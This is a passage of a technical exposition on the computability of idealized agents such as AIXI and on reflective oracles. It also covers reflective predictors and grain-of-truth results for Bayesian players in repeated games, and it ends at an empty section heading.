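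An agent with a fixed rule for ties has to recognise them. Suppose action *a* pays 0 and action *b* pays 2⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of outputs that program e ever lists. If e lists infinitely many, *b* pays 0. A program can approach *b*'s reward by guessing 1 and halving the guess each time e lists an output. If there are three outputs, the guesses are 1, ½, ¼ and then ⅛ forever. But the reward is positive exactly when e lists finitely many outputs. Whether it does is a Σ⁰₂-complete question, so no ordinary program's guesses always settle on the right answer. An agent with the rule "take *b* only if it is strictly better" is therefore not limit-computable. The same rule was limit-computable in the earlier example, where the reward was 2⁻ˢ for a program that halts at step s, because a program could approximate that reward to a stated precision.

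The proof that AINU is Π⁰₂-hard uses an environment in which such a tie can occur. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every step. The value of action α is a sum of infinitely many shares, and share i is included only if program n halts on input i. The actions tie exactly when program n halts on every input, and the agent must take α in a tie. Always taking β is also optimal in this environment, so the difficulty comes entirely from the rule for ties.

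Even if ties can be broken either way, some environments have no limit-computable optimal policy. Let n now be the number of a program that has a halting oracle and chooses α or β when given its own number. We change the environment so that α loses some of its shares if program n chooses α, and β loses some if it chooses β. This is possible because "program n chooses α" is Σ⁰₂, meaning that it holds exactly when some witness has no counterexample. The environment assigns one share to each candidate witness and awards it once a counterexample is found, so it never awards the share of a genuine witness. Whenever program n makes a choice, an optimal policy must take the other action. If an optimal policy were limit-computable, some program with a halting oracle would compute its choice for every n, and that choice would be wrong for the program's own number.

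AIXI's lower bound is weaker because this construction needs exact ties. The other environments in a universal mixture shift the values of both actions, which may break the tie. If AIXI's actions tied after only finitely many histories, exact recursive AIXI would be limit-computable, since a table could store those cases. Leike and Hutter leave open how often ties occur for iterative AIXI.

AIMU's actions are easier to compute, because a program can approximate their values to a stated precision and permanently rule out an action once another is certainly better. If the program always guesses the first action on a fixed list that it has not yet ruled out, it changes its guess at most n − 1 times before settling on an optimal action, where n is the number of actions.

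### Two definitions of a limit-computable value

The reward 2⁻ᴺ also shows that two definitions of limit-computability in the literature differ. Under the one used so far, a real-valued function f is limit-computable if computable guesses converge to f(x) for every x. The reward satisfies this definition. Leike and Hutter's stricter formal definition requires the question "is f(x) greater than q?" to be Δ⁰₂ for fractions q, and the reward fails this requirement at q = 0.

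The definitions agree for a single real number. *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* credits Ho with the limit lemma for real values, by which a halting oracle yields approximations that eventually show whether the number is above or below a fraction q, unless it equals q. The number can equal at most one fraction, which can be written into the program. This can fail for a function, because it may equal q for infinitely many inputs and there may be no way to recognise them.

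Subtracting one number that meets the stricter definition from another can also give a number that does not meet it, although Leike and Hutter assume otherwise in their proofs. The number √2 + 2⁻ᴺ is always irrational, so a halting oracle can always determine whether it is greater than q. Subtracting √2 leaves 2⁻ᴺ, for which the oracle cannot always do this. Leike and Hutter note that their results also hold under a slightly different definition, and the proof that follows needs only convergence.

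### Switching only for a clear lead

An agent can avoid the problem of ties by ignoring small differences. Suppose the guesses at the values of n actions converge. The agent keeps its current action until the guess for some rival is more than ε higher, and then switches to the action with the highest guess.

This agent switches only finitely often. After some stage K, every guess is within ε/4 of the true value. At any later switch, the new action's guess leads by more than ε, and errors in the two guesses account for at most ε/2 of that lead, so the new action's true value is higher by more than ε/2. Since the true value rises at each switch, the agent never returns to an action it has left, and it makes at most n − 1 switches after stage K. Its final action is within ε of the best, because after the last switch no other action's guess leads by more than ε, and the guesses converge to the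 true values. The agent doesn't need to know K to follow the rule.

Small losses at each decision can add up to a large one. Suppose the discounts are 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on, and that at every step one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.1. Taking the 0.1 once and acting optimally afterwards has value 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.991, which is within 0.01 of the optimum. Taking it every time has value 0.1. Leike and Hutter define an ε-optimal policy by its total loss, but their proof limits only the loss from each choice. Shrinking that limit over time fixes the proof. If the limit is ε/4 at the first time step, ε/8 at the second, and so on, the losses add up to at most ε/2.

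For recursive AIXI, a program can bound the number of switches after any given history. Every action's value is divided by the same quantity, Γₜ times the probability of the history. The program can estimate the values before division in a way that never requires lowering an estimate. It first waits until it finds a positive lower bound d on the divisor. It then switches only when another action's undivided estimate exceeds the current action's by more than ε times the best lower bound found so far. Each switch therefore moves to an action whose estimate is more than εd higher, and no estimate can exceed the sum of all the discounts. If that sum is 1, there are at most 1/(εd) switches, or 10,000 for ε = 0.1 and d = 0.001. The program can compute how many switches may remain, but not when they will happen.

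### Must an ideal be limit-computable?

Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit-computable. They consider their search for one successful because ε-optimal recursive AIXI qualifies, as does another of their agents, which explores more. The result for AINU supports a looser requirement. In some environments no exactly optimal policy is limit-computable, but for any ε, a program can converge to a policy within ε of the optimum. An ideal can therefore guide practice if its ε-optimal versions are limit-computable, even if the exact version is not.

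In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) seek a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent in it, and identifies the best action available to the agent. They accept that nobody could run such a procedure, but argue that people who cannot state it are probably not ready to design practical methods that approximate it. Even a definition that assumed a halting oracle and knowledge of all arithmetical truths, a set that no level of the arithmetical hierarchy contains, would be great progress in their view. Approximating the definition on a real machine would be a separate problem.

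Leike and Hutter's results give a reason to check computability early, because a natural-looking definition can turn out to have no limit-computable ε-optimal version. A limit-computable definition can still be wrong, since even an agent that always takes the first action on its list is computable. The flaw in iterative AIXI, that it disregards rewards it has already received, is visible without placing the agent in the hierarchy. AIXI doesn't settle the question that Soares and Fallenstein ask, because it stands outside its environment and never has to consider what would happen if a program inside that environment returned something other than its actual output.

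In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard argues against using infinite sets to define agents. He cites an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and replaces AIXI's universal machine with programs that have finite memory. A deterministic program with b bits of memory has at most 2ᵇ states. If it runs for more than 2ᵇ steps, it has repeated a state and will never halt, so its halting problem is decidable. If values come from a finite list, a program can also recognise every tie between them.

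This makes the agent computable in principle, but the waiting times can be impractically long. With only 300 bits of memory, 2ᵇ is already about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. Hibbard considers inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed to be the more serious problems, and notes that the resources needed to compute his agent's model grow exponentially with the length of the history. An agent with limited resources also cannot work out what it would decide with more, so Hibbard proposes one that learns from its own past how its actions, including those that increase its resources, affect the values it achieves.

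## Reflective oracles: answering questions about oneself without deciding halting

AIXI's mixture leaves out worlds that contain another AIXI, and a halting oracle does not fill this gap. Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that may consult that same oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random.

### The definition

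A probabilistic program is one that can toss coins. On a given input, it outputs 1 with probability P₁ and 0 with probability P₀, and otherwise it runs forever. The programs here can also query the oracle, so P₁ and P₀ depend on the oracle's answers.

A query (T, x, p) consists of a program T, an input x and a threshold p, which is a fraction from 0 to 1. It asks, roughly, whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes or no, and it may toss a fresh coin each time. The probability of a yes to each query therefore describes the oracle completely. In the version that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use, an oracle is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

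- If P₁ > p, the oracle answers yes with certainty.
- If P₀ > 1 − p, the oracle answers no with certainty.

In all other cases, the probability of a yes can be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose T always halts and outputs 1 with probability P₁ = 0.3. The oracle answers yes for every threshold below 0.3 and no for every threshold above it. It can give either answer only at exactly 0.3. A program can find P₁ by repeated halving, starting with the thresholds 0.5 (no), 0.25 (yes) and 0.375 (no). After n queries, it has determined P₁ to within 2⁻ⁿ. If a threshold equals P₁, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves P₁ at one end of the remaining interval, so the search still converges to it.

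### The liar program

The liar program L asks an oracle whether L will output 1 with probability above ½, then does the opposite of what the oracle says. If the oracle says yes with probability a, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a and 0 with probability a. The oracle can answer consistently only by saying yes half the time.

If a is below ½, L outputs 1 with probability above ½, so the oracle must say yes with certainty, and a would have to be 1. If a is above ½, L outputs 0 with probability above ½, so a would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so a must be ½. If the threshold is 0.7 instead, the same argument shows that the oracle says yes with probability 0.3 and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

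An agreeable program, which outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, constrains the oracle less. With a threshold of ½, the oracle may always say yes, always say no, or toss a fair coin, because the program's response makes each of these correct.

### Programs that never answer

Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, but the definition does not constrain its answers in between. Wyeth and colleagues also require a single cutoff, in this case from 0.3 to 0.5, below which the oracle answers yes and above which it answers no. With a cutoff of 0.4, the oracle treats T as a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The oracle thus *completes* a semimeasure into a measure.

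*Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) shows that the oracle cannot instead report that T may run forever. The proof uses a program that queries the oracle about whether it will run forever, and does so exactly if the answer is no. A random answer might avoid the contradiction if the program queries the oracle only once, but not if it keeps querying. Suppose a program repeatedly queries whether it runs forever with probability above ½, and halts at the first yes. If a yes has any positive probability, the program is certain to halt eventually, so the answer should always be no. If a yes has probability 0, the program runs forever, so the answer should always be yes.

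A reflective oracle can handle a similar program because it is allowed to be wrong about programs that never halt. This program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above ½, repeats the query after every yes, and outputs 1 at the first no. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes every time. The program then runs forever, so it never produces an output that contradicts the oracle.

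### Why consistent answers exist

For the liar, the proof finds where two graphs cross. The program's text gives P₁ = 1 − a, a falling straight line. The oracle's conditions give a = 0 when P₁ is below ½, a = 1 when it is above ½, and any value of a when it is exactly ½. Their graph is a step with a vertical segment at P₁ = ½, which the line crosses at a = ½. If the oracle could not randomise, the step would have a gap there instead, and the line would pass through without meeting the step.

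Fallenstein and colleagues extend this argument to all queries at once. Call a *candidate* any assignment of a probability of yes to every query, and of a claimed probability of output 1 to every program at every point in its computation. Each candidate has a set of *updates*, which are the candidates that follow from it by these rules:

- The new probability of yes at threshold p is 1 if the old claimed probability is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything if the two are equal.
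- The new claim about a program that has just output 0 or 1 is that output. If the program is about to take an ordinary step, the new claim is the old claim about its next state. If it is about to toss a coin or call the oracle, the new claim is the average of the old claims about the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

Any candidate that is one of its own updates gives a reflective oracle. Applying the rules n times shows that its claim about a program is at least the probability that the program outputs 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within n steps. In the limit, the claim lies between P₁ and 1 − P₀. The first rule then gives both conditions in the definition.

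Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952, guarantees that such a candidate exists. The theorem requires, among other things, that the average of any two updates of a candidate is also an update. The proof therefore needs randomised answers at the threshold, because the average of a definite yes and a definite no is neither. The theorem also requires that when a sequence of candidates and their updates both converge, the limit of the updates is an update of the limit of the candidates. This holds because claims that converge to a number above p are eventually above p, so the answers are eventually yes.

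The proof gives no method for finding a reflective oracle. As Wyeth and colleagues remark, it seemed possible that the completed probabilities were outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

### Finding an oracle by search

Leike and colleagues proved that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their construction lists all queries and builds up the answers level by level. A *partial oracle* of level k assigns each of the first k queries a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ partial oracles of level k, so there are 25 at level 2, 729 at level 3 and about 10³⁰ at level 10.

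An ordinary program can test a partial oracle in finite time by running the programs in the first k queries for k steps each. When one of them asks a query to which the partial oracle gives the value v, the test continues with a yes with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and with a no with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, replacing negative numbers with 0. With the remaining probability, it stops the run without an output. It also stops the run if the program asks a query further down the list. Because of these losses, the test never overestimates P₁ or P₀ for any full oracle near the partial one. It rejects the partial oracle if, for one of the first k queries, the estimate of P₁ is above p and the value is not 1, or the estimate of P₀ is above 1 − p and the value is not 0. (Leike and colleagues subtract only half of 2⁻ᵏ, which is too little to ensure that the estimates never fall from one level to the next.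 Wyeth and colleagues use the full amount.)

The search starts at level 1 and moves up one level at a time. At each move it looks for a partial oracle that passes the test and changes none of the earlier values by more than 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If there is none, it goes back a level and tries another option.

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists, and rounding its values gives a partial oracle that passes at every level, so the search always has one left to try. Each level has finitely many partial oracles, and the search leaves one only after finding that every way of extending it fails. If the search records these failures, its choice at level k changes at most (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ − 1 times, or 24 times at level 2. The choice at every level therefore settles. Once the choice at level k settles, its values are within 2⁻ᵏ of their limits.

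The limit is reflective because the estimates of P₁ and P₀ rise towards the true probabilities from level to level. If P₁ is above p, its estimate eventually exceeds p, and from then on the test accepts only the value 1. The argument for P₀ is the same.

The liar program illustrates the search. Suppose its query is early in the list and the program finishes within k steps. If the query has the value v, the test estimates P₁ as 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ and P₀ as v − 2⁻ᵏ, so it rejects every value more than 2⁻ᵏ from ½. At level 3, the remaining values are 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8. If the search chooses 3/8, it must then choose 7/16, then 15/32, and so on towards ½.

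Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to programs with more than two possible outputs. Each output then has its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. If a program never halts and has three possible outputs, the cutoffs could be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but they could not all be 0.5. Their search adds tests to reject partial oracles whose answers already rule out a total of 1.

### Uncomputable, but too weak to decide halting

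No ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle's probabilities to a stated precision. If one could, we could write a program D that estimates, to within ⅓, the probability that the oracle answers yes to the query (D, ½). D outputs 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. Since D always halts and never tosses a coin, it outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, so a reflective oracle must answer the query with certainty. The true probability of a yes is then 0 or 1, and an error of ⅓ can't move the estimate across ½. D therefore outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either way the oracle's answer is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is reflective.

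The same program D, with one addition, shows that a limit-computable reflective oracle O cannot decide halting. Suppose some program using O answered every halting question correctly with probability above ½. Asking O about that program at threshold ½ would then give the right answer with certainty, so programs that use O would have a halting oracle. By the limit lemma, a program with a halting oracle can compute O's probabilities to within ⅓. D could therefore compute the probability that O answers yes to its query and do the opposite, again without any randomness, which leads to the same contradiction.

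Limit-computable reflective oracles therefore lie strictly between ordinary programs and halting oracles. Leike and colleagues state the result as "no single program decides halting with *every* reflective oracle." The word "every" is needed because a program can decide halting with some of them. Wyeth and colleagues show that the oracle's answers about a program that never halts can be chosen freely and then extended to a full reflective oracle. Let Z be a program that runs forever on every input, and let the oracle answer yes about Z on input n exactly when program n halts. A program can then decide whether program n halts by asking the oracle about Z on input n. By the argument above, such an oracle is not limit-computable.

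### What the free answers hide

For any program e, we can write a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + 2⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ if e halts at step s, and with probability exactly ½ if e never halts. It tosses a coin and outputs 1 on heads. On tails it runs e, tossing another coin at each step, and outputs 0 at the next tails or 1 if e halts first. A device that always correctly answered "is the probability of 1 greater than ½?" would decide whether e halts. A reflective oracle must answer yes if e halts, but it may also answer yes if e never halts. Repeated halving does not help, because it only produces ever shorter intervals that contain ½. As with the reward of 2⁻ˢ earlier, the oracle can identify the better of two options when one is better, but its answers need not show whether the two are equal.

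Leike and colleagues attribute this loss of information to randomising, but a deterministic problem suggests that the freedom to give any answer in certain cases is enough to cause it. In the *consistent guessing problem*, named by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a guesser must answer true or false for every program. The answer must be right if the program returns true or false, and can be either if the program never halts. No program can do this, since another program could look up the guess about itself and return the opposite. But the forum post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that access to a consistent guesser is not enough to decide halting, as Andrew Drucker had proved earlier.

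The main step is to show that if a program M halts with every consistent guesser, an ordinary program can eventually confirm this. The ordinary program runs M on all possible series of guesses at once, and drops a series when a program it covers returns the opposite of the guess. If guessers could decide halting, an ordinary program could confirm in the same way that a program with a halting oracle halts. A halting oracle would then solve the halting problem for programs that use it, which is impossible.

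These guessers never randomise, and don't need to, because their questions are only about ordinary programs. Randomising lets a reflective oracle answer questions about programs that consult the oracle itself.

A commenter on the post connects both cases with the low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in the early 1970s. An oracle is *low* if a halting oracle can solve the halting problem for programs that use it. The theorem says that if a computable tree with limited branching has an infinite path, it has a low one. The partial oracles that pass the test in the search above form such a tree, and every infinite path is a reflective oracle, so some reflective oracles are low. An ordinary halting oracle can determine whether a given deterministic computation that uses a low reflective oracle's probabilities ever stops.

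### A predictor that belongs to its own class

With a deterministic oracle, the best predictor always lies a level above its own hypotheses. Kusum contrasts this with the class of hypotheses obtained by completing every program that uses a fixed reflective oracle O. A program that uses O can approximate the forecasts of each hypothesis ν in this class by binary search, so it can also approximate from below a mixture of them all, with weights 2^(−K(ν)), as in AIXI's mixture. The mixture's next-symbol probabilities may sum to less than one, but the oracle completes it into a predictor ξ that belongs to the class. For every ν in the class, ξ gives every string x at least the probability 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

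Putnam's diagonal argument fails against ξ, even though a program can consult O about ξ's next forecast and output the less likely bit. Call this adversary's distribution over bit sequences ν. Whenever ξ gives the two bits unequal probabilities, ν gives the adversary's bit probability 1 and ξ gives it less than ½, so the probability ξ assigns to the whole sequence shrinks relative to ν's by a factor of more than 2. On average, this can happen at most K(ν) times. Against an adversary with a 1,000-bit description, ξ therefore makes, on average, at most 1,000 forecasts other than exactly ½. When the forecast is ½, neither bit is less likely and the oracle may answer at random, and the adversary's bits must become more and more like fair coin tosses.

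If O is limit-computable, so are ξ's forecasts. The forecasts of ordinary Solomonoff induction are also limit-computable, but its class does not contain the best predictor's forecasts in this usable form.

Kusum also asks whether the forecasts of a best predictor contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class. For an altered version of ξ, they do. The altered predictor uses the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on as storage. To store the probability p that a hypothesis gives to the next bit being 1 after some history, it forecasts a 1 with probability ⅓ + p/3 after the assigned storage history. For example, p = 0.6 is stored as about 0.533, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers it. No sequence passes through more than one storage history, so the change lowers the probability the predictor gives to any sequence by at most a factor of 3. Whether the original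 ξ has this property is still open.

### Patterns that fix only some of the bits

Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, but no program can compute the odd-numbered bits. A predictor should still learn the even bits, but Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff's M can fail to. If an adversary uses M's forecasts to choose the odd bits, M infinitely often gives the correct even bit a probability clearly below 1. The normalised version of M does learn such patterns.

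Kusum proves a general result for the reflective predictor. A partial pattern consists of two computable functions, which give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1 after each history. For the repeated bits, both bounds equal the previous bit at even positions, and the bounds are 0 and 1 at odd positions. Let dₜ be the distance from ξ's forecast at step t to the permitted interval. Under every distribution that respects the bounds, computable or not,

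2 E[d₁² + d₂² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length of the shortest description of the bounds and C is a constant. If K + C is 1,000 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 34,700 over the whole infinite sequence. So the forecasts converge to the permitted intervals, and ξ's probability for each repeated bit tends to 1.

The proof compares ξ with a corrected copy, which moves each forecast that falls outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. Under any distribution that respects the bounds, each correction improves the expected logarithmic score by at least 2dₜ². But a program with the oracle can compute the corrected copy from ξ's forecasts, so the copy belongs to the class, and its total advantage over ξ is at most (K + C) ln 2. The argument fails for M because a copy that uses M's forecasts may not belong to the class that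 M covers.

The result covers patterns that fix the probability of the next bit instead of the bit itself, such as "after two 1s, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.8". Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had asked whether the normalised version of M learns these patterns. Kusum answers this only for the reflective predictor.

### Which reflective oracle?

The definition permits three different answers about the agreeable program and, under the single-cutoff rule, any completion of a program that never halts. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability distribution over bit sequences, even an uncomputable one, is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle is enough for all of them, because there are more distributions than programs. What counts as "computable with a reflective oracle" therefore depends on the oracle. The distributions that an ordinary program can approximate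 to a stated precision are computable with every reflective oracle, but whether all reflective oracles have anything else in common is an open question.

The text of the agreeable program does not determine what it outputs, so a yes answer from the oracle is partly arbitrary. In the limit-computable construction, the answer may depend on the order in which the search tries its options, which has nothing to do with the program. Two agents that consult different reflective oracles can also make incompatible forecasts about the same program text, because the program behaves differently with each oracle. The definition guarantees consistency only among programs that share an oracle.

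### Stopping the search early

In practice, one has to stop the limit-computable construction at some level, and the answers at that level may contradict one another. If the liar's query has the value 3/8, the liar outputs 1 with probability 5/8, so a reflective oracle would have to answer yes with certainty. This error shrinks as the level rises, but other errors can be as large as possible. For example, a program might compute for 1,000 steps and then output 1. Through level 999, the test gives no evidence about the program's output, so the query at threshold ½ can have the value 0. At level 1,000, the test requires the value 1, which no small change can reach, so the search must go back to the level where the query first appeared. No program can compute how long to wait until such reversals are over for every query, since it could then approximate the oracle to a stated precision.

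For some finite sets of queries, consistent answers are computable. Fallenstein and colleagues consider sets in which every program always halts and calls the oracle a bounded number of times, using only queries from the same set. They reduce finding consistent answers to solving a finite game, which an ordinary program can do. The liar's query forms such a set by itself. But no program can decide which sets qualify, because a program that runs another program e and then outputs 1 can belong to such a set only if e halts.

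The forum post *resource limited reflective oracles* proposes to avoid this problem by requiring correct answers only about programs that finish within a time limit. If the limit depended only on the length of the input, a program could ask the oracle about itself with a much larger input, and that program could do the same, until one had enough time to finish any halting computation. The post therefore does not let the limit grow along a chain of calls. This leaves finitely many queries to answer, so the oracle would be computable. A commenter noted that the proof that such oracles exist does not seem rigorous, but expected that it could be repaired.

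## Agents that share one reflective oracle

Players who consult the same reflective oracle can predict opponents who are also predicting them. Leike and colleagues used this to address a problem that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993, and Wyeth and colleagues corrected and completed the solution.

### The grain of truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play the same game, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it after every round, and does what is best given its current beliefs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε this way. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium if every prior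 contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

This condition is hard to meet because the other players are also responding to priors. Suppose player 2's best strategy, given its beliefs, is missing from the class of strategies that player 1 considers possible. We can add it, but this changes player 1's beliefs and may change player 1's best strategy to one that player 2 had not considered. Adding that strategy may then change player 2's best strategy, and so on. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over the class.

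Some small classes have this property. Take a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

The strategy gₜ cooperates through round t and then defects forever. If the other player defects earlier, gₜ defects forever from the next round on. The class contains every gₜ and g∞, which never defects first. Once anyone has defected, both players expect endless defection, and the best reply to that is to defect. Until then, a player only has to decide when to defect. For example, suppose a player is sure that its opponent is g₁₀, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its best strategy is g₉, which defects in round 10, one round before its opponent would. Two Bayesian players with priors over the class end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some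 round on.

The class loses the property if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who thinks its opponent may be using tit for tat can have reason to cooperate right after a defection, to try to restore cooperation. No strategy in the enlarged class does this. Leike and colleagues consider the example typical because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

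### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in a wide range of repeated games, no class of strategies meets all of these requirements:

- *Learnability:* each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry:* the class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- *Purity:* there is a fixed ε > 0 such that every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only takes actions that the randomising strategy takes with probability above ε.
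- *Consistency:* each player always has an ε-best response in the class, meaning one whose value is within ε of the best achievable.

Matching Pennies shows why these requirements conflict, since two deterministic players cannot both predict correctly and act on their predictions.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. A player who maximises expected payoff randomises only if two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. The random amounts give such ties probability 0, so the players do not randomise. If they also learned to predict each other, each would exploit the other, so they must fail to learn to predict each other.

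### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues fix one reflective oracle O and consider the class of all strategies that a probabilistic program can carry out with O. For any choice of O, this class includes every strategy that an ordinary program can approximate to a stated precision.

Suppose the game is computable and the opponents' strategies are in this class. To one player, the game and its opponents together form an environment whose probabilities a program with O can approximate to any precision. The program can then approximate the value of each action, because discounting limits how much distant rounds matter. To choose between actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1, the player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

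½(1 + V(α) − V(β))

and otherwise outputs 0. It asks O whether the probability of a 1 is above ½, then takes α after a yes and β after a no. If one action is better, the oracle must name it. If they tie, either answer is correct. With more than two actions, the player compares them in pairs and keeps the winner. The best response is therefore in the class. Exactly optimal policies can fail to be limit-computable when an agent has to recognise ties, but this player never needs to know whether there is one.

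A Bayesian player also needs a prior over the whole class. Give each strategy π a weight w(π) that a program can approximate from below, such as 2^(−K(π)). The weighted mixture of all strategies may not belong to the class. To find its probability for the next action, one has to divide by its probability for the earlier ones, and lower bounds on a divisor give no lower bound on the quotient. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that uses its own number. After a history h, Q takes action a with probability

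Σ w(π) π(h) π(a | h) / ζ(h).

Here π(h) is the probability that π takes the actions in h when it receives the percepts in h. The divisor ζ(h) is the same probability for Q, after the oracle has completed Q's output probabilities so that they sum to 1. Q can approximate ζ(h) from both sides by asking the oracle about Q. Multiplying through by ζ(h) shows that ζ assigns every series of actions at least w(π) times the probability that π assigns it. So ζ belongs to the class and contains a grain of truth for every member.

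A player who expects each opponent to follow ζ has a best response in the class, and the opponents' copies of ζ already allow for that response. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem therefore implies that in any computable repeated game, for every ε, with probability 1, play eventually stays within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues show that the players don't also need to know that the others are Bayesian, as Leike and colleagues had thought they did.

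### Matching Pennies with an oracle

Let a and b be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads, and suppose that each player knows the other's program. A player gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

Player 1 wins if the coins match, so heads has value b and tails has value 1 − b. The comparison program outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + b − (1 − b)) = b. Player 1 therefore chooses heads if the oracle answers yes to "is b above ½?" Player 2 wins if the coins differ, so heads has value 1 − a and tails has value a. By the same calculation, player 2 chooses heads if the oracle answers yes to "is 1 − a above ½?"

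If b is above ½, player 1 gets a definite yes, so a = 1. Player 2 then gets a definite no, so b = 0, which is a contradiction. If b is below ½, then a = 0 and so b = 1, which is also a contradiction. So b = ½, and the same reasoning gives a = ½. Each player applies a fixed rule to the oracle's answer, so all the randomness comes from the oracle.

Players who start with ζ instead of knowing each other's programs have to learn. If they care almost only about the current round, they eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. A Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't randomise, but these deterministic responses are typically not computable with the oracle, so the class does not contain them.

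For the same reason, the class violates purity, so Nachbar's theorem does not apply. One strategy on the list of programs asks the oracle in round t whether program number t is more likely than not to take action 1, and does the opposite. If program t is a deterministic strategy, the two are certain to differ in round t, so no deterministic strategy in the class can be a counterpart to this one. When the strategy reaches its own number, it asks about itself and does the opposite, as the liar program does, and the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2.

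Foster and Young's argument fails because the oracle can adjust probabilities until two actions tie exactly. If player 1 wins 1.5 instead of 1 by matching on heads, the oracle moves b to 0.4, where 1.5b = 1 − b. It can make similar adjustments in the mixture ζ by choosing how to complete programs that may never halt. This reply only covers payoffs that a program can compute. A number drawn from a continuous distribution is uncomputable with probability 1, so the convergence theorem leaves out almost all of the games that Foster and Young consider.

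### When the players do not know the game

In an unknown game, Bayesian players may never learn to play best responses to each other, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe a game of Matching Pennies in which player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always chooses heads, so their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Player 1 would do better by always choosing heads, and player 2 by repeating tails, tails, heads. But both can be acting optimally by their own beliefs if each gives a high prior probability to worlds where any departure from its current pattern brings a reward of 0 forever. Neither player tests this belief, because doing so would risk losing its current average reward.

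Wyeth and colleagues therefore turn to Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The resulting exploration overcomes such priors. The player's beliefs cover every environment that a program can compute with O, so it need not know in advance that other players exist. In every computable game, and for every ε, the probability that a player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1. The players learn only about situations that arise, so they may still be badly prepared for others.

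The prior for Thompson sampling must add up to 1, and a program with the oracle must be able to approximate it to a stated precision. The weights 2^(−K) that AIXI uses add up to less than 1, so a draw from them could fail to produce an environment.

### What limit computability leaves open

If O is limit-computable, so are all these strategies, meaning an ordinary program can produce estimates that converge to each action's probability. To settle on an action, a player draws a random number u between 0 and 1 once, then guesses "heads" whenever u is below the current estimate of the probability of heads. With probability 1, u differs from the limit of these estimates, so the guessed action changes only finitely often.

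The theorem on unknown games implies that no program can compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could approximate one of the theorem's strategies to within 0.1. A computable game with two actions could then run that program in every round, find an action that the strategy takes with probability at most 0.6, and reward only that action. The strategy would earn at most 0.6 per round on average when it could have earned 1, so it would always fall at least 0.4 short of the best achievable value, which contradicts the theorem.

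The theorems also give no bound on how many rounds convergence takes. As with Solomonoff's predictions, a standard bound quoted in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* limits the total expected prediction loss to log₂(1/w) bits if the true process has prior weight w, but the losses may come at any point in the game. The convergence theorems describe players who use the limiting probabilities, so they do not apply to players who stop the approximation early and act on a guess.

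### An agent that predicts its own policy

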